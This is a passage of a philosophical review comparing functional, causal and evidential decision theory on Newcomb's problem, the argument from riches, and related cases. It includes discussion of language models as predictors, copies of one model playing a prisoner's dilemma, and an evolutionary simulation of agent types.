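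Critics have also questioned whether Centaur models how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could fit choices that no human made. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about inferring from matching behaviour that the model works like the mind.

In Newcomb's problem, what an FDT agent should do depends on how the program predicts her choice. If it extrapolates from her past choices, its forecast stays the same when she imagines her procedure returning something different now, so she should take both boxes. If it has learned to work through the problem as she does, its forecast may depend on her procedure. She cannot tell from its accuracy alone which kind of program she faces.

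### Models that predict models

In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained a language model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a different model to predict the first one. Every model they tested predicted itself better than other models predicted it. If a model knew itself only through the training examples, it should have had no consistent advantage, because the other model learned from similar examples. Greater ability also cannot be the whole explanation if each of two models predicts itself better than the other predicts it.

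*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an objection to this result. Other researchers found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would lead one to expect. The paper concludes that models do predict themselves better than others, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of how they process information.

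The objection does not threaten functional decision theory, because two calculators can give the same answer without either inspecting itself. If a model predicts a similar model by working out what it would itself do in the same position, the forecast depends on a procedure they share. A dissimilar model that has only learned regularities from examples is more like the predictor who sorts people into categories. These studies compare predictors with one another, but they do not measure how accurately any of them predicts choices in Newcomb's problem or a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

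### Two runs of the same model

A predictor needs no training of its own if it can run a second copy of the language model it is predicting. A trained language model uses a fixed set of numbers, its weights, to turn any text into probabilities for the next word. Two copies with the same weights calculate the same probabilities from the same text, even if they never communicate. This makes them much closer to the philosophers' twin than two people could be.

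The runs can still differ because the program usually picks each word at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cooperates with probability *p*. Their choices match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and each copy receives on average

$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2$$

| *p* | Chance that the choices match | Average payoff |
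|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

An FDT agent treats *p*, the probability of cooperating, as the output of the shared procedure and sets it to 1. If sampling makes each copy defect one time in ten, the copies lose little. Their probabilities are linked, but their random draws are independent, so one copy drawing "defect" does not make the other more likely to do so.

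Sampling can make a model's choices vary more when it writes out its reasoning before choosing. Each sampled word becomes part of the text the model continues from, so two runs can follow different arguments from the same starting point. The slot-machine test gives an idea of how far runs can diverge. With the same weights, instructions and schedule of rounds, some of Namazova and colleagues' runs of Centaur kept choosing one machine to the end, while others kept switching as if at random. How much this affects a single choice depends on whether most lines of reasoning lead to the same answer.

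Park and colleagues provide some evidence of how closely two runs of the same model match. They simulated 200 of their participants twice with identical prompts. The two runs made the same choice in the five games 87% to 89% of the time, while the participants repeated their own choices 53% of the time. The average correlation between the runs was 0.84, compared with 0.44 for the participants. But the model was imitating people and wasn't playing against its copy. The figures also cover games in which players choose an amount of money, so the match in the prisoner's dilemma alone could be higher or lower.

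A difference in the prompt can affect a model's choice more than sampling does. The same weights cooperated in 100% of runs when the prompt included no information about a person, 98% when it included demographic facts and 68% when it included survey answers. If an agent's copy has received different instructions, it is running the same procedure on a different input, so her output need not determine the copy's.

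Copies of an agent also need not produce matching outputs when they have different roles. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, one copy might be the driver, who decides whether to stop, and another the passenger, who decides whether to pay. The driver can still predict the passenger's choice by simulating what it would do in the passenger's place.

An opponent with different weights is even less like a copy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations cooperate differently. Its prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds against the same player, so some of the difference may come from how the models respond to earlier moves. Still, a model that knows only that its opponent is some other language model has little reason to assume they share a decision procedure.

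None of this evidence includes a match rate for a one-shot dilemma in which a model is told that it faces a copy of itself. An experimenter could obtain one by telling the model that its opponent has the same weights and prompt, then changing the opponent's prompt, role or weights one at a time. The results would also show whether the model's choices fit CDT or FDT.

### Accuracy and the thresholds

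The next table compares two of these predictors with what the cases require. It assumes that the average correlation of 0.84 between two runs holds for a single two-option choice, in which case *a* − *b* would also be about 0.84.

| Case | What it requires | Forecast of a person from an interview | Second run of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, or the twins' payoffs | *a* − *b* above 0.001 | 0.07, enough | 0.84, enough |
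| Prisoner's dilemma for $3, $2, $1 and $0 | *a* − *b* above 0.5 | 0.07, too low | 0.84, enough |
| Mechanical blackmail | Under 1 error in 1,000 about agents who would refuse | Far too many errors | No figure |
| Bomb, if her life is worth $1,000,000 to her | Under about 1 error in 10,000 | Far too many errors | No figure |

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also needs little accuracy for paying to have the higher expected value. If the driver believed 78% of the passengers who would pay and 70% of those who would not, paying would have an expected value of about $779,000 and refusing $700,000. These rates come from a different kind of choice, though, and nobody in Park's experiment knew that a machine would predict their choices. An agent in Newcomb's problem knows their choice is being predicted and may choose differently as a result.

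An FDT agent would also ask whether the forecast depends on her decision procedure. According to Park and colleagues, the model either found answers that a person had already given in passing during the interview or inferred them from facts about that person. For instance, it could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Short summaries of the facts predicted survey answers almost as well as the full transcripts, at 68.7% compared with 69.4%. Predicting answers this way resembles sorting people into categories much more than following their reasoning. But with a million dollars at stake, an FDT agent would take one box even if there were only a small chance that the forecast depended on her procedure.

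The blackmail and Bomb cases require error rates so low that researchers could realistically measure them only for programs. Even 200 runs without a defection show only that the true rate is probably below 1.5%. Establishing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without an error, and below one in 10,000 about 30,000. An experimenter can run a program that many times from the same starting point, but a person remembers having made the choice before.

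## Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Even a mediocre predictor makes one-boxers richer on average than two-boxers, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Causal theorists answer that the predictor gives the money to people who are about to choose irrationally. Functional theorists reply that he gives it to people who are about to take one box, and that anyone can do so.

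### Riches that were never on offer

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis argues that two-boxers like himself never had a choice about whether to get a million. When a typical two-boxer chose, box B was already empty. She could take $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. A typical one-boxer could take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and she took the smaller sum. She ended up richer because the predictor expected her to one-box, not because she chose better.

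Lewis traced the dispute to two kinds of conditional sentence, which can both be true of the same person. One-boxers are convinced by "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire," while two-boxers prefer to say that someone who takes both boxes would have received $1,000 less by taking only one.

Gibbard and Harper had already concluded in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that when a good predictor pays people richly for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", because the irrational choice comes after the money and does not cause it.

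James Joyce's 1999 version of the story, quoted in *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018), illustrates the same point. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing the bill on Monday does not change your bank balance. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce concludes that being in a situation that punishes rational predispositions is no reason to think less of an agent.

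This reply defends two-boxing but gives no further reason to two-box. Like the dominance argument, it assumes that an agent's options are whatever her act could bring about with the contents of the box held fixed.

### Could a predictor do the same to one-boxers?

Lewis wondered whether one-boxers also had to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. If a predictor could enrich people for being irrational by the one-boxers' own standard, one-boxers would have to admit that getting rich doesn't show that a choice was rational. Lewis regretfully concluded that no predictor can reward an evidential theorist who knows the rules for being irrational by that standard.

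Suppose the predictor announces that he will fill box B if and only if he forecasts the choice that is irrational under EDT. There are three possibilities:

- One-boxing is the irrational choice. He then fills the box for people he expects to one-box, so one-boxing is excellent news and EDT recommends it.
- Two-boxing is the irrational choice. He then fills the box for people he expects to two-box, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
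- The choices are equally good. He then never fills the box, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the choices are not equally good.

Under EDT, nobody could set up a game that announces a large enough reward for an irrational choice, because the reward would make that choice rational. The predictor could reward a choice that is irrational under EDT only by surprise, and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know about the reward in advance. Under CDT, the predictor can announce a reward for an irrational choice, because two-boxing is still $1,000 better when one-boxing is rewarded. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its own view of what the one-boxers' riches prove.

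Some of Lewis's listeners thought the new game was possible after all. An evidential theorist who was certain she would choose rationally might conclude that her box was almost certainly empty, and then take both. Lewis answered that someone who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

His argument also protects FDT. If the forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, a large enough reward for being predicted to make a choice makes that choice the best output. A problem in which FDT agents clearly lose must therefore base the reward on something else, such as their decision theory, their behaviour in another problem, or a comparison with a copy.

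### Did both have the same opportunities?

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow examines the causal reply through a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took two. Their predictor was 90% reliable. Chloe says the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her.

Chloe then reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Both women had found the million missing, but another player, Fred, saw the million and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, although he ended up richer than she did, so riches can't always be a sign of rationality. Gallow attributes this argument to Gibbard and Harper. Erica answers that Fred faced a different choice because he had different evidence, whereas she and Chloe had the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, took a similar view in 2014.

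The example is a problem for evidential theorists, who recommend taking one box only when the agent can't see inside. Functional theorists avoid this problem because they think Fred chose correctly, though most people find his choice foolish.

Erica's next argument is about averages. If she and Chloe played many times, she would make $900,000 a game and Chloe would make $101,000. Chloe replies that they should compare their choices over the same series of boxes:

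| | Box B full 90% of the time, as for one-boxers | Box B full 10% of the time, as for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. Chloe compares the two figures in each column and finds that two-boxing yields $1,000 more. Her table is the dominance table with averages in place of single outcomes, so it adds no new evidence for two-boxing. It does illustrate that causal theorists use "equal opportunities" to mean an equal share of full boxes.

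Chloe's rule has a problem in a game with a black door and a white door, because it makes both choices irrational. The predictor puts $100 behind the door he expects the player not to choose, and he is right 80% of the time. If Chloe always chose black, she would average $20 a game, while white would have averaged $80. If she always chose white, black would have done better.

Chloe tries comparing strategies over the series she would face if she were equally likely to choose either door. Every strategy then seems to earn $50. Erica points out that Chloe would earn $20, because the predictor can foresee how she breaks the tie. Chloe ends up with a new causal theory, in which the mark of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run, not the wealth she has.

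Functional theorists can say that Erica and Chloe had equal opportunities from the start. The same predictor applied the same rule to both, and either could have won the million by being someone who decides to take one box. For a causal theorist, their opportunities were unequal if one player's box was full and the other's was empty, even though the predictor used the same rule.

### Testing acts and testing theories

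Greene suggests treating the dispute as a question about experimental design. A pharmacologist who wants to know what a drug does varies the drug and controls for other influences. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, but she must first choose what to vary:

| What varies | What the experimenter controls for | Richer in Newcomb's problem | Richer when both boxes are visibly full |
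|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act does not affect | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory does not affect | One-boxers | One-boxers |

The first two rows match the advice of CDT and EDT. The third matches FDT's advice, because a person's decision theory exists before the forecast and influences it. In the last column, the third row's experiment also counts people who never see a full box because the predictor expected them to take both boxes.

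Greene prefers the third experiment. He argues that if we set aside differences in goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational people should do best, and that it would be odd to treat their rationality as another handicap. A causal theorist can answer that a person in front of two boxes is choosing an act rather than a theory.

The third experiment, the prisoner's dilemma between twins, also supports less of FDT than it first seems to. Neither twin's theory affects the other's. If an experimenter changed one twin's theory and held the other's fixed, that twin would get a better outcome by defecting. The experimenter would have to change both theories at once to find that cooperating is better, as FDT says, and a causal theorist will ask what justifies changing both.

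Greene corrects both sides on whether the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor does not pay people for being irrational, because his rule refers to a forecast of one-boxing and not to irrationality. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the predictor pays for a predicted choice that is in fact irrational. Greene thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents end up poorer here, without trying to play it down.

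### Choosing by the alphabet

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems do reward bad theories. They imagine an agent who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. This rule usually serves her badly, but she does well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. Nobody would conclude from this that choosing alphabetically is rational, and a causal theorist may likewise deny that the predictor's reward makes one-boxing rational.

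They answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what someone chooses, not to how they reach the decision. We can check this with the alphabetical chooser. If the options are "one box" and "two boxes", she takes one box and usually finds the million. If they are "both boxes" and "one box", she takes both and usually gets $1,000. Her reasoning is equally bad each time, so the difference in what she usually gets comes from her choice.

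Newcomb's problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem. A predictor who scanned people's brains and punished anyone who followed CDT would be unfair. Greene similarly distinguishes rewards that depend essentially on a person's decision theory from rewards that don't, and puts Newcomb's problem in the second group.

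Defenders of FDT also accuse causal theorists of begging the question. The claim that a problem rewards irrationality may explain why a theory with known faults does well in one odd case. EDT has such a fault, because it seems to tell people not to smoke in the lesion case. But to use this explanation against FDT, a critic must already have shown that FDT is irrational. Critics can try to show this with cases such as Bomb, but then their argument depends on Bomb rather than on the predictor's policy.

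In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the definition of fairness leaves the meaning of "depends" open. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causal theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the payoff also depends on the contents of a box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz grants that under a third reading FDT agents do best in many fair problems, though not all, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

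### A game against the FDT agent's copy

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise a difficulty for FDT. Suppose someone owns a copy of an FDT agent and punishes whoever acts as the copy does. For example, each player presses a red or a green button and wins $1,000,000 if she presses a different button from the copy. The FDT agent always loses, because the copy presses whatever she presses. A CDT agent wins if she guesses the copy's choice correctly.

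The rules don't refer to any player's decision theory. If the copy presses green, everyone who presses red wins and everyone who presses green loses, so the game looks fair by the definition. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares find it intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who plays against a copy of himself and also loses. They don't know how to find a matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

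The difficulty partly disappears if players can toss private coins. An FDT agent can then press each button with probability one half. Her copy does the same with a separate coin, so she wins half the time, and so does everybody else.

Without coins, though, her excuse resembles the two-boxer's. She says she never had a chance to win, since no output of her procedure would have won. A causal theorist can answer that she pressed green and that red would have won. In Newcomb's problem the two sides switch roles. The causal theorist says the million was never available to the two-boxer, and the functional theorist answers that a different output of the two-boxer's procedure would have won it.

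A reader of Schwarz's post found a less artificial case, which Schwarz then spelled out. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT implies he should do on Friday. If FDT had implied that he should keep the money, she would have paid him only $10. Fred can refuse without any bad consequences.

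Fred would end up with $10 if FDT returned "keep" and $20 − $9 = $11 if it returned "give back", so an FDT agent gives back the $9 to secure the larger payment. But Alice looked up the theory rather than the person, so she pays everyone $20, including CDT agents, who keep all of it.

The comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for the copy game would give a different result here. If Alice had consulted CDT instead of FDT, she would have found that it recommends "keep" and would have paid $10. A CDT agent makes $10 in that game, and an FDT agent makes $11 in the original. But the CDT agent makes $9 more than the FDT agent in the original game, and a functional theorist needs a reason, one that doesn't already assume FDT, to ignore that result.

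Defenders of FDT, when it helps their case, use much the same argument about unequal opportunities that two-boxers make about their empty boxes. In Schwarz's Procreation case, an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and lives well. One reader called the comparison misleading because the two agents face different payoffs. A CDT agent who declines to have children has a good life, but an FDT agent who declines would never have been born.

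### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a demon who rewards two-boxers. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but she has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this new version. People who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

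Yudkowsky and Soares had classed a similar mind reader as unfair because she rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between this mind reader and Newcomb's predictor, since each gives a million to people with a certain disposition. A functional theorist would say that an agent facing Newcomb's predictor can settle what he forecast by deciding which boxes to take. In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent's decision about the boxes makes no difference to the forecast. But this distinction matters only to someone who already accepts that a decision can settle an earlier forecast.

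Schwarz uses the case to challenge the claim that one-boxers do better overall. Suppose that an agent will meet one of the two demons, that neither ever errs, and that *w* is the probability of meeting the original one. Her two possible dispositions are worth:

- One-boxing in the original problem: 1,000,000*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*)
- Two-boxing in the original problem: 1,000*w* + 1,001,000(1 − *w*)

The first is better when *w* is above 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. Schwarz says nobody can tell which demon is more likely without knowing more about the world.

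FDT handles this mixture better than his example suggests. Since FDT's formula doesn't condition on what the agent sees, an FDT agent who meets the original demon still considers how her output would have affected what she received from the vengeful one. If she had thought the vengeful demon more likely, she would take both boxes from either demon. She does badly only when she meets the demon she had considered less likely.

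One reader argued that vengeful demons are rare, while people often decide whether to trust someone based on an impression of her character. Schwarz doubted that such situations resemble Newcomb's problem. They would if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation.

### Acts, dispositions and designs

Much of the argument about riches runs together three questions, and a causal theorist can answer each differently.

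One question is which act is best in the agent's current situation. If she sees two full boxes, taking both gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000. In the discussion of *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes judging theories by their results across many such situations, however the agent came to be in them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test. A reader objects that the situations in which FDT agents lose can't arise with perfect predictors and rarely arise with good ones. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this shows which theory is right. He admits that he can't prove his own test is better.

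Which disposition is best to have is a separate question. Causal theorists already accept that an agent benefits from binding herself, before the forecast, to take one box. Schwarz adds that such an agent would later take the box without deciding anything. In his view, a rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, but she could never rationally decide to.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives another example of the difference between evaluating a disposition and evaluating what it leads to. If someone paid you whenever you honestly believed the conclusion of a fallacious argument, being gullible would make you money, but the arguments would still be fallacious. This example is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, since the payment depends on how you reason. But as with Parfit's hitchhiker, you need a further premise to conclude that an act is rational because a beneficial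 disposition produces it.

FDT supplies that premise by denying that the agent has two things to evaluate. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that agents may be unable to choose their decision procedure, but insist that they can choose its output. Since the prediction and the act both depend on that output, on their view the agent determines both when she decides, whereas a causal theorist thinks she determines only the act.

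An engineer deciding what agent to build can change its goals as well as its decision theory, and must consider the environment it will act in. For a world like ours, *On Functional Decision Theory* recommends a CDT agent who cares about others. In the twins' dilemma, cooperating costs an agent $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000 more, so a CDT agent cooperates if she values a dollar for her twin more than a tenth of a cent for herself. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because leaving the $1,000 benefits nobody. Schwarz thinks this hardly matters, since such problems practically never arise.

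Another reader compared decision problems to the tests that programmers run on small pieces of code. The reader argued that a correct theory should pass them all, and that changing an agent's goals to get the right result only hides the fault. Schwarz replied that someone must first decide what counts as passing, and that he thought FDT failed every test in his post.

An engineer who chose by results might not build FDT exactly as published, either. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that an agent who knew it would face certain simple games would adopt updateless decision theory instead. According to a later note in the post, this may not apply to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent chooses a whole policy. If someone punished agents for using FDT, the engineer would avoid both versions.

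### An evolutionary model

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tries to settle the matter by simulation. In his first game, 10,000 agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. The agents are Defectors, who stand in for CDT agents, Cooperators, who always cooperate, and FDT agents. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the other's type that is correct 90% of the time.

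Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always make the same choice. With these payoffs, FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. If the three types are equally common, the average payoffs are:

| Type | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| FDT agents | 6.8 |
| Defectors | 6.1 |
| Cooperators | 3.1 |

Each generation played 100 rounds. Then 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed to a random type. FDT agents eventually dominated if the signal was correct at least about 65% of the time. At 60% or below, they never cooperated and spread no faster than Defectors.

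They also took over from a large CDT majority, but only because of the random changes of type. When Topper switched these off, CDT agents stayed in the majority by about nine to one.

The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, played by 3,000 agents, half CDT and half FDT. The prizes are 1,000 and 10,000, and the predictor is 99% accurate. FDT agents average 9,910 a game and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs. FDT has no advantage when the predictor is too inaccurate for the prizes, because FDT agents then take both boxes too.

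These results show that conditional cooperation can spread when others can detect it, but not that agents need FDT to cooperate this way. A type with no decision theory, built to cooperate whenever the signal indicates its own type, would also earn 6.8 in the first game.

The model also leaves out impostors. Suppose a single newcomer sends the same signals as an FDT agent but always defects. FDT agents would cooperate with it nine times in ten, and it would average 7.8, more than any type in the table. If impostors became more common, FDT agents would have to trust the signal less. Topper rules this out by tying each type's signals to its behaviour, much as Parfit's hitchhiker cannot help showing whether she will pay.

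Topper would rather settle the transparent-box problem with evidence than with philosophical argument. But his simulation adds up what agents earn over all their games, including the games that go well because of what a predictor expected. A causal theorist can accept all his results about which disposition spreads and still say that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both.

### Which premises each side needs

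A functional theorist needs two premises to conclude from the one-boxers' wealth that one-boxing is rational. The first is that a theory is better if its followers do better in fair problems. The second is that a problem can be fair even when the payoff depends on a choice only through a prediction of that choice. A causal theorist might grant the first, as Chloe nearly does, provided that the comparison holds the contents of the boxes fixed, but he will reject the second.

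Causal theorists need the premise that one-boxing is irrational to conclude that the predictor rewards irrationality. They base this premise on the view that an agent's options include only what the agent's act can affect. Functional theorists reject that view, so the conclusion won't persuade them.

Counting the money can't decide between these premises, because they determine whose money to compare. *Richness and rationality* likewise defends the view that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate about CDT, and attributes this view to Lewis and Terry Horgan. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would like a simple formal test for whether a problem is fair, but don't have one. To persuade a causal theorist, such a test would have to count Newcomb's problem as fair and the copy game as unfair without relying on subjunctive dependence.
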